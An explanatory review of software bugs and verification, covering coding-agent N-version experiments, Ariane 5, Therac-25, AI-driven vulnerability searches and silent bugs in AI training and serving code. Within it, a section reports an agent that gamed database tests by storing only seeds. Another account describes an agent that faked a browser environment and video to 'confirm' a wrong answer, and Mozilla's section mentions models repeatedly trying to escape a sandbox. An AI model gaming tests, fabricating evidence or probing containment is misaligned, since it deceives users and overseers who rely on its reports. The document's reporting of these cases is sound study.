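*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI in place of the students. The researchers gave the original specification to five coding tools running 23 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, and asked for the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 random tests. Most of the others produced no usable program or one that crashed at once.

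| | Students (1986) | Coding agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the main test | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed in a million inputs | 6 (22%) | 27 (56%) |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Most failures by one program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | about 127 | about 115 |
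| Average failures when three programs vote | about 37 | 131 |

The agents' programs failed about half as often as the students' programs, but when programs voted in groups of three, the agents' groups failed more than three times as often as the students' groups. The failure counts are only roughly comparable, because the 1986 inputs imitated real radar data, while Ron and colleagues drew theirs evenly from the whole range of possible inputs. It is fairer to compare how much voting helped within each experiment. Voting reduced failures by a factor of 19 for the students' programs and by a factor of three for the agents' programs.

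Even the factor of three is due in large part to one bad program. That program failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 failed about 173 times on average, not much more than the 131 for three programs voting. Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. The results do show that voting protects against an unusually bad program, but it protected much less against mistakes that many programs shared.

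Twenty-one programs failed at least once, and in 121 of the 210 possible pairs of these programs, both failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of these pairs came from different tools or used different programming languages. The main cause of the shared failures was a geometric shortcut. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. For the points (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.1), the smallest circle has a radius of 1, but the circle through all three has a radius of about 5. A program that used the shortcut would therefore wrongly report that these points do not fit inside a circle of radius 2.

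All 11 programs that OpenAI's Codex tool contributed to the main test ran without a failure. Any one of them would have worked better than a vote among three randomly chosen programs, but nobody could have known that before the million tests.

Like the original, the experiment covers only one problem, and each combination of tool, model and language produced only one program. The specification has been public for decades, so the models may have learned from existing solutions, including wrong ones. Some failures were recorded only because the program implemented an ambiguous rule for comparing angles in a different way from the reference program.

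### Whether different models make different mistakes

A larger study suggests that the overlap also occurs outside missile geometry. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and compared the rest on about 30 further tests per problem. In 66% of pairs, the two programs failed the same ordinary tests significantly more often than expected by chance. For tests at the limits of what a problem allowed, such as the largest permitted input, the figure was 72%.

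Nogueira and colleagues also calculated how much reliability voting would have gained if failures had been independent. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of that gain, but only 24% when all five came from the same model. Switching programming languages made little difference, and asking models for unconventional solutions made almost none. Using different models is therefore the better way to get varied programs, but most of the overlap in their failures remains.

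The most accurate models in the study had the least in common with other models. This may not hold for newer models, since the study used older ones such as GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers chose problems of moderate difficulty to produce failures they could compare, so the failure rates do not apply to programming in general.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite pattern in multiple-choice questions, where more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. Both findings can be true, because the best models may rarely fail on the same question as another model but choose the same tempting wrong answer when they do.

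Shared errors can make majority voting much less accurate. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Part of the gap arises because a vote counts weak and strong models equally. Still, if 15 models were each right only 75% of the time but made their errors independently, a majority would be right on about 98% of questions.

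At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, but the vote could not pick out the correct answer. Programming has an advantage because someone can run two programs and see where they disagree. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. If we compare a faulty program with one picked at random from the other 47, there is a 57% chance that the second never failed. Every failure of the first program then shows up as a disagreement, though someone must still work out which program is right. If the second program is also faulty, it may well fail on the same inputs, and the comparison may reveal nothing.

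A model that reviews another model's code, instead of writing its own version, faces a similar difficulty. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues argue in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) that extra reviewing agents cannot eliminate the risk of accepting bad code if they all work from the same incomplete requirements. Their argument leaves open how many ordinary bugs a second model would find.

### AI-written code that passes its tests

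The same experiments show how much a small set of tests can miss. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, about a third of the programs that passed the three basic tests failed at least one later test. Of the 48 agent-written programs that passed 200 random tests for the missile problem, 21 failed at least one of the next million. A higher share of the students' programs, 21 of 27, passed 200 tests and later failed.

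However, the failures were usually rare. All but the worst program in the agents' group failed on at most one input in 1,000, so 200 tests would usually miss these failures.

Both studies used small, self-contained problems with exact right answers. Most professional programmers change large existing programs, and the people responsible for a project, called maintainers, decide whether to accept each change. Even if a change passes every test, they may reject it because it is hard to understand, breaks an unwritten rule of the project or will cause trouble later.

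Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) measures how well AI models meet such standards. Maintainers of open-source projects wrote the grading criteria, which cover correctness, design and thoroughness. A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and other solutions receive a weighted score. The results in October 2026 included the following.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
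|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |

The models scored lower on version 2.0 because its tasks are larger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code on average, and its criteria are stricter. The gap between the best and worst of these four models also grew from about 7 points to 19, so models that look similar on one set of tasks can differ widely on another.

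A score of 45.5% is an average of partial scores, so it does not mean that maintainers would accept 45.5% of the model's changes. A correct program can lose points for poor design, so the score is not a bug rate either. The scores compare models with one another and cannot show whether human programmers would do better. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and has a commercial interest in how people judge such tools.

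### The database that stopped storing data

A program can also pass its tests because the agent that wrote it found a way around them. The best-known recent example is in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (2026), by Liu, Krentsel and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley. They used coding agents to write key-value stores, which are simple databases that save a value under a name, or key, and return it on request. The agents revised each program over many rounds to make it faster, and each new version had to pass correctness tests.

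After about 12 rounds without progress, one program became roughly six times faster. A human reviewer, surprised by the gain, read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that was supposed to look up stored data. The test used a fixed formula to generate each value from its key and a 16-byte number called a seed. The program stored only the seed for each key and recalculated the value each time the test read it, so all its data fitted in memory. Every answer in the test was correct, but the program would have lost a user's real data, such as a photograph or a bank balance.

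Ion Stoica, one of the researchers, later told the story at a conference. Lorica (2026) retells it in *One question I'd ask every team building agents* as a story about an agent that had stopped storing data. The original account differs only in that the program still stored the seeds.

Krentsel and colleagues, from the same group, identify two causes. The written requirements did not state that the database must keep whatever values its users supply, and the tests used predictable values that were unlike real data. The first cause is debatable. An example specification in the original paper requires a read to return the last value written. A program that can return only values from one formula breaks that rule when someone saves any other value. If the same rule applied here, the requirement was adequate and the tests were too narrow to enforce it. In that case, no one could have completed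 a proof that this program met the requirement for every possible value.

The Berkeley researchers recommend test values that a program cannot reconstruct. They also suggest restarting the database during a test, or limiting its memory, to check that it has really stored the data.

Another of their programs exploited a different regularity in one set of test data, where the keys were whole numbers packed closely together. To save time, the program used each number directly as a position in memory instead of calculating one. With text keys or widely spaced numbers, different entries would have ended up in the same place and the program would have returned wrong data without any warning. A third program took no such shortcut but still failed. The researchers had allowed it 8 GB of memory, and it used all of it before it had any work to do, then crashed within 30 seconds. The specification did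 not require the program to leave some memory free, because the specification's author assumed that any sensible programmer would do so.

These cases come from the researchers' own development work, so they show that such failures happen but not how often. The agents were also under constant pressure to increase speed, which rewards shortcuts more than an ordinary request for a working program would. Liu and colleagues later added an AI auditor that periodically inspects the code for tricks and writes new tests to catch them. With the auditor, the agents produced databases for 18 sets of requirements. All passed the enlarged tests and were faster than the best existing systems, by up to 4.6 times. Those tests cannot show whether any of the databases contained a trick that the auditor had missed.

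Evidence that an agent supplies about its own work needs separate checking too. The programmer Dan Luu describes an example from mid-2025 in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*. He asked a coding agent to find which change to a program had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, the agent named a plausible change and reported that a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for a video, and the agent produced a convincing one in which the feature worked before the change and failed after it. When he tried both versions himself, he found that the agent had built an artificial browser environment to fake the result. The next change it named was correct.

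## The record of deployed software written by people

Most deployed software is far longer than the programs in these experiments. Engineers compare programs of different lengths by bug density, the number of known bugs per thousand lines of code. When Yampolskiy argues that software is full of bugs, he cites densities from 2.3 to 50. The figure of 2.3 comes from a 1989 overview of verification methods by Wallace and Fujii, and the figure of 50 comes from a 2013 article in The Engineer about a new verification system.

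Other estimates suggest that 50 is high for finished software and that rates below 2.3 are possible. The 1993 edition of Steve McConnell's programming handbook *Code Complete* gave 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of delivered code, and the 2004 edition gave 1 to 25. McConnell also collected figures from more careful developers. In the table, "cleanroom" projects are those whose programmers check their code by mathematical reasoning before anyone runs it.

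| Software | Bugs per thousand lines | When developers found them |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft applications, around 1990 | 10 to 20 | In testing before release |
| Microsoft applications, around 1990 | 0.5 | After release |
| Cleanroom projects | 3 | In testing before release |
| Cleanroom projects | 0.1 | After release |
| Space Shuttle flight software | about 0.004 | After delivery |

The number of bugs per line of Microsoft's code differs by a factor of at least 20 depending on the stage at which counting starts, so a figure that doesn't specify the stage means little. The figure also depends on whether trivial faults, such as a misspelt menu, are included and how thoroughly people looked for bugs. An AI model's weights are not lines of code, so these densities can only apply to the software around them.

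The Shuttle figure comes from Charles Fishman's *They Write the Right Stuff* (1996). The program had 420,000 lines, and its last 11 versions had 17 known errors in total. Fishman estimated that a commercial program of similar complexity would have about 5,000 errors. The Shuttle team had 260 people and cost about $35 million a year, or $83 per line. The program's specifications ran to 40,000 pages, and a change of 6,366 lines for satellite navigation took 2,500 pages to specify. When the team found an error, it also looked for similar errors elsewhere and for the step in its process that had let the error through.

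The Shuttle's software was not always so reliable. In April 1981 NASA postponed the first launch by two days because the backup computer could not synchronise with the four main ones. According to NASA's John Garman, the fault had a 1 in 67 chance of appearing each time the main computers started.

### Ariane 5

A program with very few bugs can still fail disastrously because of one. On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket swerved and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. An inquiry board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions published its report that July, and traced the failure to software that engineers had reused from Ariane 4:

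1. A routine in the unit that measured the rocket's position and motion calculated a value related to horizontal velocity. The value was useful only before lift-off, but the routine kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because Ariane 4 had needed this in case of a late pause in the countdown.
2. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity about five times as fast as Ariane 4. The value passed 32,767, the largest number that a signed 16-bit integer can hold, and converting it to that format caused an error.
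3. The unit shut itself down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit ran identical software and had failed in the same way a twentieth of a second earlier.
4. The main computer mistook the failed unit's diagnostic message for flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

The programmers knew that seven conversions could overflow. They protected four and left the other three, partly to keep the processor's workload below 80%. They reasoned that the unprotected values could never get too large, which was true on Ariane 4. The project partners then agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements.

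An ordinary test would have caught this bug. The board found that feeding the unit simulated signals from an Ariane 5 flight would have exposed it, and simulations after the accident reproduced the failure. Trying to prove that the conversion works for every velocity would also have exposed the bug, because the proof would have failed, but a proof that assumed Ariane 4's velocities would have succeeded. The written requirements contained no Ariane 5 trajectory, so anyone attempting the proof would have had to choose a velocity limit, and might then have asked where it came from. A proof that the unit shuts down after an error would have succeeded, even though that shutdown led to the loss of the rocket.

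### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. At least three of them died as a result. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the events in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The Therac-25 could treat patients with a weak beam of electrons, or with X-rays that it made by firing a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on without the target in place, the patient received a huge overdose. The earlier Therac-20 had hardware interlocks, separate devices that prevented this whatever the software did. AECL left them out of the Therac-25 and relied on its software.

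In two accidents at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, the operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program could fail to register a correction made during that time. The turntable then moved to the electron position while the beam stayed at X-ray strength. Slow typists never triggered the bug, and the hospital's physicist could reproduce it only after practising the edit until it was fast enough.

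A different bug caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington. The program used a one-byte variable to show whether it still had to check the turntable, and any number except zero meant "check". The program added 1 to the variable on every pass through a loop instead of setting it to a fixed number. One byte can hold only the numbers 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass the variable returned to zero and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong place.

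Testers could have found either bug, but only by trying unusual timings. Pressing the button a thousand times at random moments, with the turntable in the wrong place, would have had about a 98% chance of exposing the Yakima bug. AECL instead cited 2,700 hours of use. By the 3/n rule, even 2,700 hours without a failure would support only the claim that the failure rate was below one per 900 hours. AECL's safety analysis nevertheless gave a probability of 10<sup>−11</sup> that the computer would select the wrong energy, without justifying the figure.

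The software had almost no written specification to prove it against, but the essential requirement is short. The strong beam must never come on unless the target is in place. Either bug would have made an attempt to prove this for every possible order of events fail.

The Therac-20's software also contained the Tyler bug. Students at a teaching centre in Chicago who typed unusual sequences kept blowing fuses and tripping circuit breakers, but nobody was hurt because the interlocks shut off the beam. Leveson and Turner therefore warned against treating such accidents as one bug to find and fix. A designer who assumes that the software will sometimes fail can add a simple device that makes the failure harmless.

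The Ariane 5 and Therac-25 failures became famous because their consequences were severe and investigators had good reason to examine them closely. They show how bugs cause harm, but not how many bugs deployed programs contain or how often those bugs matter.

### AI searches of well-tested programs

Searching many programs again with a new method is a better way to measure what earlier checks missed. The main automated method before 2026 was fuzzing, which runs a program on vast numbers of automatically generated inputs, usually to make it crash. Google has offered a free fuzzing service called OSS-Fuzz to open-source projects since 2016. By May 2025 it had helped developers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities (bugs an attacker might exploit) in about 1,000 projects.

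In February 2026 Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic used the model Claude Opus 4.6 to search open-source projects, some of which had already undergone millions of hours of fuzzing. They confirmed more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities. One was in CGIF, a library for processing GIF images, which assumed that compressed data never takes up more space than the original. Its compression method keeps a table of repeated sequences and adds a reset code to the output whenever the table fills up. For some images the extra codes make the output longer than the input, and the program writes past the end of the memory it has reserved. Even tests that ran every line and took every branch could have missed this, because it requires a particular sequence of operations. (Attempts to prove programs correct also turn up such errors, as Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification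 feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports.)

In April, Anthropic followed this with a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model to secure their software. The Logic's *Anthropic says its latest AI model has found thousands of security holes* reported a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The May figures below come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. The November figures, which include other Claude models, come from Anthropic's public dashboard.

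| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |

Help Net Security put 6,202 of the May total at high or critical severity. The false-alarm rate among reviewed findings was 9.2% in May and 5.8% in November, but it may be higher among the 31,590 that no outside firm had reviewed, because reviewers gave priority to findings that looked serious rather than checking a random sample. The confirmed findings include duplicates of known bugs and some that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside review.

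Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had more control over the process because it could check and fix its own code. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, by Mozilla's engineers, reports 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Mythos Preview found 271 of the bugs, all fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of these high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Two of the bugs it made public were 15 and 20 years old. Another resembled the Ariane error, because a web page with more than 65,535 table rows could overflow a 16-bit number. Fuzzers had missed this bug for years.

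Mozilla's earlier experiments with models such as GPT-4 had produced too many false alarms to be practical. The newer agents wrote and ran a test case for each suspected bug, so they could discard any they failed to reproduce. An intermediate search with Opus 4.6 covered nearly 6,000 files and led to 112 reports, of which Mozilla confirmed 22 as security bugs, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. The other 90 reports may have included real bugs that don't affect security.

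Mozilla bases the rating on the type of crash and generally doesn't build an attack to test the bug, so a high rating doesn't mean that anyone could have used the bug to take over a computer. Firefox runs each site's code in a sandbox, so an attacker usually has to combine several bugs. Mozilla also saw the models repeatedly try to escape the sandbox by a route that an earlier design change had closed. Like the interlocks on the Therac-20, that change protected people without requiring anyone to find every bug.

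The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that two replication efforts cast doubt on whether only Mythos Preview could find such bugs, though they did not dispute its overall performance. In one of them, the security company AISLE gave eight models the piece of code containing a FreeBSD bug that Anthropic had showcased, and all eight caught it. The models did not have to decide where in a large program to look. The confirmed bugs had still survived years of human review and fuzzing, whichever model deserves credit for finding them.

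### Estimating what both methods miss

AI searches also miss bugs. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared two tools that Google uses on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Over six months, the AI system BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37, with an overlap of 25%.

The overlap makes it possible to estimate how many vulnerabilities both tools missed, much as biologists estimate a fish population by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. If the 25% is a share of all the different vulnerabilities found, the tools shared about 16 out of 66. In that case, BigSleep found about 16 of Fuzzilli's 37, or 43%. If it also found 43% of all the vulnerabilities, there were about 104 in total, and both tools missed about 38.

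That estimate is very sensitive to the overlap. Groß considers 25% too low, probably because developers often fix a bug that one tool reports before the other can find it. In his separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, the overlap was roughly 60%. With the same totals, that overlap would mean the tools missed only about three bugs. But the calculation also assumes that the tools find bugs independently. If some bugs are easy for both and others are hard for both, as the failures of the student programs suggest, the true number of missed bugs is higher.

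### Bugs that do not cause a crash

Most of these searches favoured bugs that are easy to confirm. Carlini and colleagues looked for memory errors because a crash or a standard tool can reveal them. A logic bug, in which a program runs normally but breaks a rule it should follow, gives no such signal. For example, Anthropic's dashboard lists a bug in the encryption library wolfSSL that let anyone forge a digital signature in one scheme by setting two numbers in it, r and s, to zero. wolfSSL did not crash when it accepted the forgery, so a fuzzer would not detect the bug unless someone had programmed it to check which signatures are valid.

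Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest ones worked best. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* that the researchers found previously unknown flaws in macOS, the Rust compiler, the security-chip project Caliptra and eBPF. eBPF accepts only programs its verifier can prove safe, so even software built around automatic proof can contain logic bugs.

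Settings can also conflict without causing a crash. *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code* (Rohlf, 2026) describes a search for code that attackers can reach but shouldn't be able to. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Claude examined more than five million lines in 25 open-source projects and flagged 493 issues. An issue may be exposed code with no known bug, so the 493 are not all confirmed vulnerabilities. All 11 projects that required a login had code that outsiders could reach before logging in.

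Claude also found 162 risky combinations of settings that the software accepted without a warning, 94 of which switched off a security control. In one program, an administrator could require every client to prove its identity with a certificate. A different setting, meant only to delay this check, cancelled it, so the server would accept anyone. The conflict was 21 years old, and the documentation did not mention it.

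Testers can easily miss such conflicts because settings can combine in so many ways. The 25 projects had 3,842 settings that affected security. If spread evenly, these would form about 290,000 pairs within the same project, not counting groups of three. An attempt to prove that the server never accepts a client without a certificate when the administrator requires one would have failed and exposed the conflict.

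Four unrelated projects had also made the same mistake. Each let administrators block clients by name, but if address lookups were switched off, the software could not match a name to an incoming connection and let blocked clients in. Separate teams in the N-version experiments had likewise overlooked the same cases.

### Whether programmers remove bugs faster than they add them

Bug counts depend heavily on how hard people search. Mozilla's monthly fixes rose about 17-fold because its engineers had a better way to find bugs, and most likely not because Firefox had suddenly become worse. A falling number of reports may mean that a program has fewer bugs left, or that the available methods have found all they can. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) studied OpenBSD over seven and a half years and found that reports of vulnerabilities in its oldest code declined. That is good evidence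 of improvement, but OpenBSD still contained the flaw that went undetected for 27 years.

Many of the bugs that remain may never matter. Keles (2026), in *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?*, describes filing more than 500 bug reports in a month and wondering whether the bugs mattered if billions of users had never run into them. This doubt is reasonable for accidental failures, since many of the bugs in IBM's large systems would almost never have caused one. It is much weaker for security, because an attacker can choose an input that no ordinary user would enter.

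Repair has become the bottleneck for known vulnerabilities. Between May and November, Anthropic's reports to maintainers rose by 3,491, while fixes rose by 532. Some maintainers will have needed more time, and Anthropic may not know of every fix. Mythos Preview found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in Microsoft's SharePoint program in April alone, and a manager said the model was finding bugs faster than engineers could fix them, according to a ProPublica investigation republished on Techdirt's *bug hunting* page.

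A growing list of known bugs doesn't mean that programs are getting worse, since the bugs existed before anyone listed them. Whether the total is falling depends on how many bugs programmers add as well as how many they fix. At Microsoft's old rate of 0.5 per thousand released lines, a million new lines would add 500 bugs. Firefox probably had fewer security bugs at the end of April 2026 than at the start, because its programmers would have had to add more than 400 that month to cancel out the fixes. There are no comparable figures for software as a whole, and AI models are increasing the amount of new code.

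Fixes can add bugs too. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin and colleagues found that between 15% and 24% of the fixes they sampled from large operating systems were wrong. If one fix in five leaves a bug of equal importance, five fixes still remove a net four bugs. AI-written fixes may do worse on difficult cases. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password asked two leading models to repair six vulnerabilities that they had chosen for their impact and complexity. The models rarely closed every known line of attack without also changing how the program behaved, and some of their repairs passed the tests without fixing the cause. Simpler bugs may be much easier for a model to fix.

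## Bugs in the code that trains and runs AI systems

The software that trains and runs AI models has bugs, like any other large program. The effects of these bugs are often harder to see, because training produces a set of weights and nobody knows in advance what those weights should be. A developer therefore can't check a new model's weights against a right answer, as a tester can with the output of a sorting routine.

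Training repeats the same few steps many times. A data pipeline turns text into tokens, the word-pieces a model reads, and marks the ones the model should learn to predict. The model gives each possible next token a probability. The code calculates the loss, which is the average of −ln p over the marked tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. It also computes the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and an optimiser uses the gradient to adjust the weights. Numerical libraries do the arithmetic, usually on many processors at once. After training, other code converts the weights to a new format and loads them onto the servers that run the model for users.

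Many bugs don't stop the loss from falling, because training adjusts the weights to fit whatever the code computes, including its mistakes. Suppose a programmer trains the model y = wx to convert miles to kilometres, but a bug in the data pipeline halves every distance in miles. Training sets the weight w to 3.2 instead of 1.6, and the loss falls almost to zero. The error appears only when someone uses the model without the faulty pipeline and gets twice the right distance.

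In *Plumbline*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that Amazon uses to check each stage separately. In September and October 2026 they tried it on five new open-weight models and three open-source frameworks for training them. They found 61 problems, 32 of them silent, meaning the run continued without an error message while the loss fell. The table gives examples from different stages.

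| Stage | Model | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Loading the released weights | gpt-oss-20b | The code swapped rows and columns in the matrices of all 32 "experts", the model's specialised sub-networks |
| Preparing the data | GLM-5.3-Flash | The code did not mark the token that ends a reply, so the model was not learning when to stop |
| Calculating the gradient | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | The code repeated a sum across eight processors, which made some gradients eight times too large |
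| Resuming an interrupted run | GLM-5.3-Flash | The optimiser lost its step count, and the loss then differed by up to 3.7% from that of an uninterrupted run |
| Exporting the trained model | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Two frameworks left out a table that forms part of the model |

The swapped matrices were square, so checking their dimensions could not reveal the error. The run began with a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, meaning the model typically gave the right token a probability of about one in 26 million instead of 23%. The loss then fell, and the run passed its final checks because they tested only whether training was stable.

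Rounding caused another silent fault in a setup that stored weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart. If the optimiser adds 0.000005 to a weight of that size, the result rounds back to the old value. A thousand such additions should raise the weight by half, but they leave it unchanged. In the setup that Wen and colleagues tested, 92% of the sampled weights that a step should have changed stayed the same, and the loss looked normal.

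Checks that compared one part of training with a trusted reference found 29 of the 32 silent problems first. Full training runs were the first to reveal 21 problems, only one of which was silent. These problems were in public frameworks that had just added support for new models, so the numbers don't measure how many such bugs affect the models that leading laboratories release.

### Tools for catching silent errors

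The developers of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, trained it on 384 processors for three and a half months. At one point the weights on different processors silently fell out of sync while the loss curve looked normal. The developers took ten days to notice the problem and four more to diagnose and fix it, according to *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025).

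Jiang and colleagues built a tool called TrainCheck to find such errors sooner. It infers rules from training runs known to be good and raises an alarm when a new run breaks one. For example, a rule might require all copies of the same weight to stay equal. TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 real silent errors that the researchers had reproduced. The University of Michigan's *Improving AI models* (2025) reports that it needed only one training step to do so, and that existing methods caught two of the 20. TrainCheck also found six previously unknown bugs in popular training libraries.

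*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compares a training program that runs on many processors with a simpler version that runs on one. It checks the intermediate results of a single step, so it can detect bugs that take much longer to show up in the loss. In one example, a bug made the program look up the wrong entries in the table that turns tokens into numbers, and the loss took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to differ from the correct program's by 3%. TTrace detected 11 known bugs and three new ones in Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework.

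Such comparisons have to allow for small rounding differences between correct programs. TTrace estimates the normal difference by running the simple version twice, the second time with tiny random changes to its inputs. Plumbline calculates s = ‖g − g<sub>ref</sub>‖ / ‖g<sub>ref</sub>‖, where g is the gradient under test and g<sub>ref</sub> is the reference gradient, and reports a fault if s is more than four times the measured noise. In a review of these checks, s was at most 3.44 times the noise in runs with no known defect and at least 4.35 times the noise in runs that failed because of a defect. The limit of four only narrowly separates the two groups, so a subtler bug could pass.

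Comparing two programs also misses any mistake they share, as in the N-version experiments. Wen and colleagues cite a study in which comparing results from ordinary processors and graphics processors missed 30 of 31 silent bugs. TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 errors, but people had already noticed those errors, so its detection rate may be lower for errors nobody has noticed. In the largest count of library bugs that Wen and colleagues cite, a 2023 study of 1,000 fixed bugs in four machine-learning frameworks, 24.3% of the bugs gave wrong results without a crash. The share among all bugs is probably higher, because developers are more likely to notice and fix a bug that stops the program.

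### The reward with the wrong sign

Most silent errors make a model somewhat worse at what its developers wanted. A bug at OpenAI in 2019 trained a model to do the opposite. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, were teaching GPT-2 to continue a passage of text in a positive tone. People compared possible continuations, and the researchers used their choices to train a reward model, which gives each continuation a score r. They then adjusted GPT-2 to maximise the average of

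R = r − β ln(π/ρ),

where π is the probability that the adjusted model gives to a continuation and ρ is the probability that the original model gave it. The second term is a penalty that keeps the model close to natural language. Without it, the model could drift into gibberish that happened to score well.

A programmer's revision of the code flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues did not publish the faulty line, though the outcome fits a program that reversed the whole of R and then reversed the penalty again. Such a program would maximise −r − β ln(π/ρ), which rewards badly rated text and still penalises gibberish. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd* suggests that someone deleted a single minus sign, but this is a guess.

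The probabilities that maximise the correct formula are proportional to ρe<sup>r/β</sup>, and those that maximise the reversed one are proportional to ρe<sup>−r/β</sup>. Suppose the original model writes something obscene 0.1% of the time, the reward model scores that text at −3 and everything else at 0, and β is 1/4. Correct training would reduce the obscene share to about one in 160 million, while reversed training would raise it to 99.4%. Gibberish with the same low score would remain extremely rare after reversed training if the original model almost never wrote it.

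Labelers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings. Because the bug caused the program to reward badly rated text, the model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished. They suggested giving labelers a way to stop training, like the cord Toyota workers can pull to halt production. A simple test before training could also have caught the bug by checking that the program gave a higher reward to a well-rated text than to a badly rated one.

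### Three faults in serving Claude

A correctly trained model can still give bad answers if the software that runs it is faulty. In August and early September 2025, three separate bugs degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models. The company explained the bugs in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

The first bug was in the routing. From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how the system distributed work increased the number, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so the bug affected some users much more than average.

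On 25 August, Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on servers that used Google's TPU chips. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the answer, so a reply in English might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The corruption affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight. Anthropic did not say what share of requests was affected.

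The remaining bug was in a compiler, and an earlier workaround had hidden it. Claude's software chooses each token from the most probable candidates, but in 2024 it occasionally dropped the most probable one. This happened because some steps used 16-bit numbers (bf16) and others used 32-bit numbers. Probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4008, for example, are equal after rounding to bf16 but different in 32 bits, so two steps could rank different tokens first. Engineers added the workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed the compiler bug. In some configurations, it caused a fast, approximate method for finding the top tokens to occasionally return completely wrong results. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5 and thought it might have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. *Demystifying the Silence of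 Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) observes that researchers have studied compilers for AI programs less than they have studied libraries and users' code.

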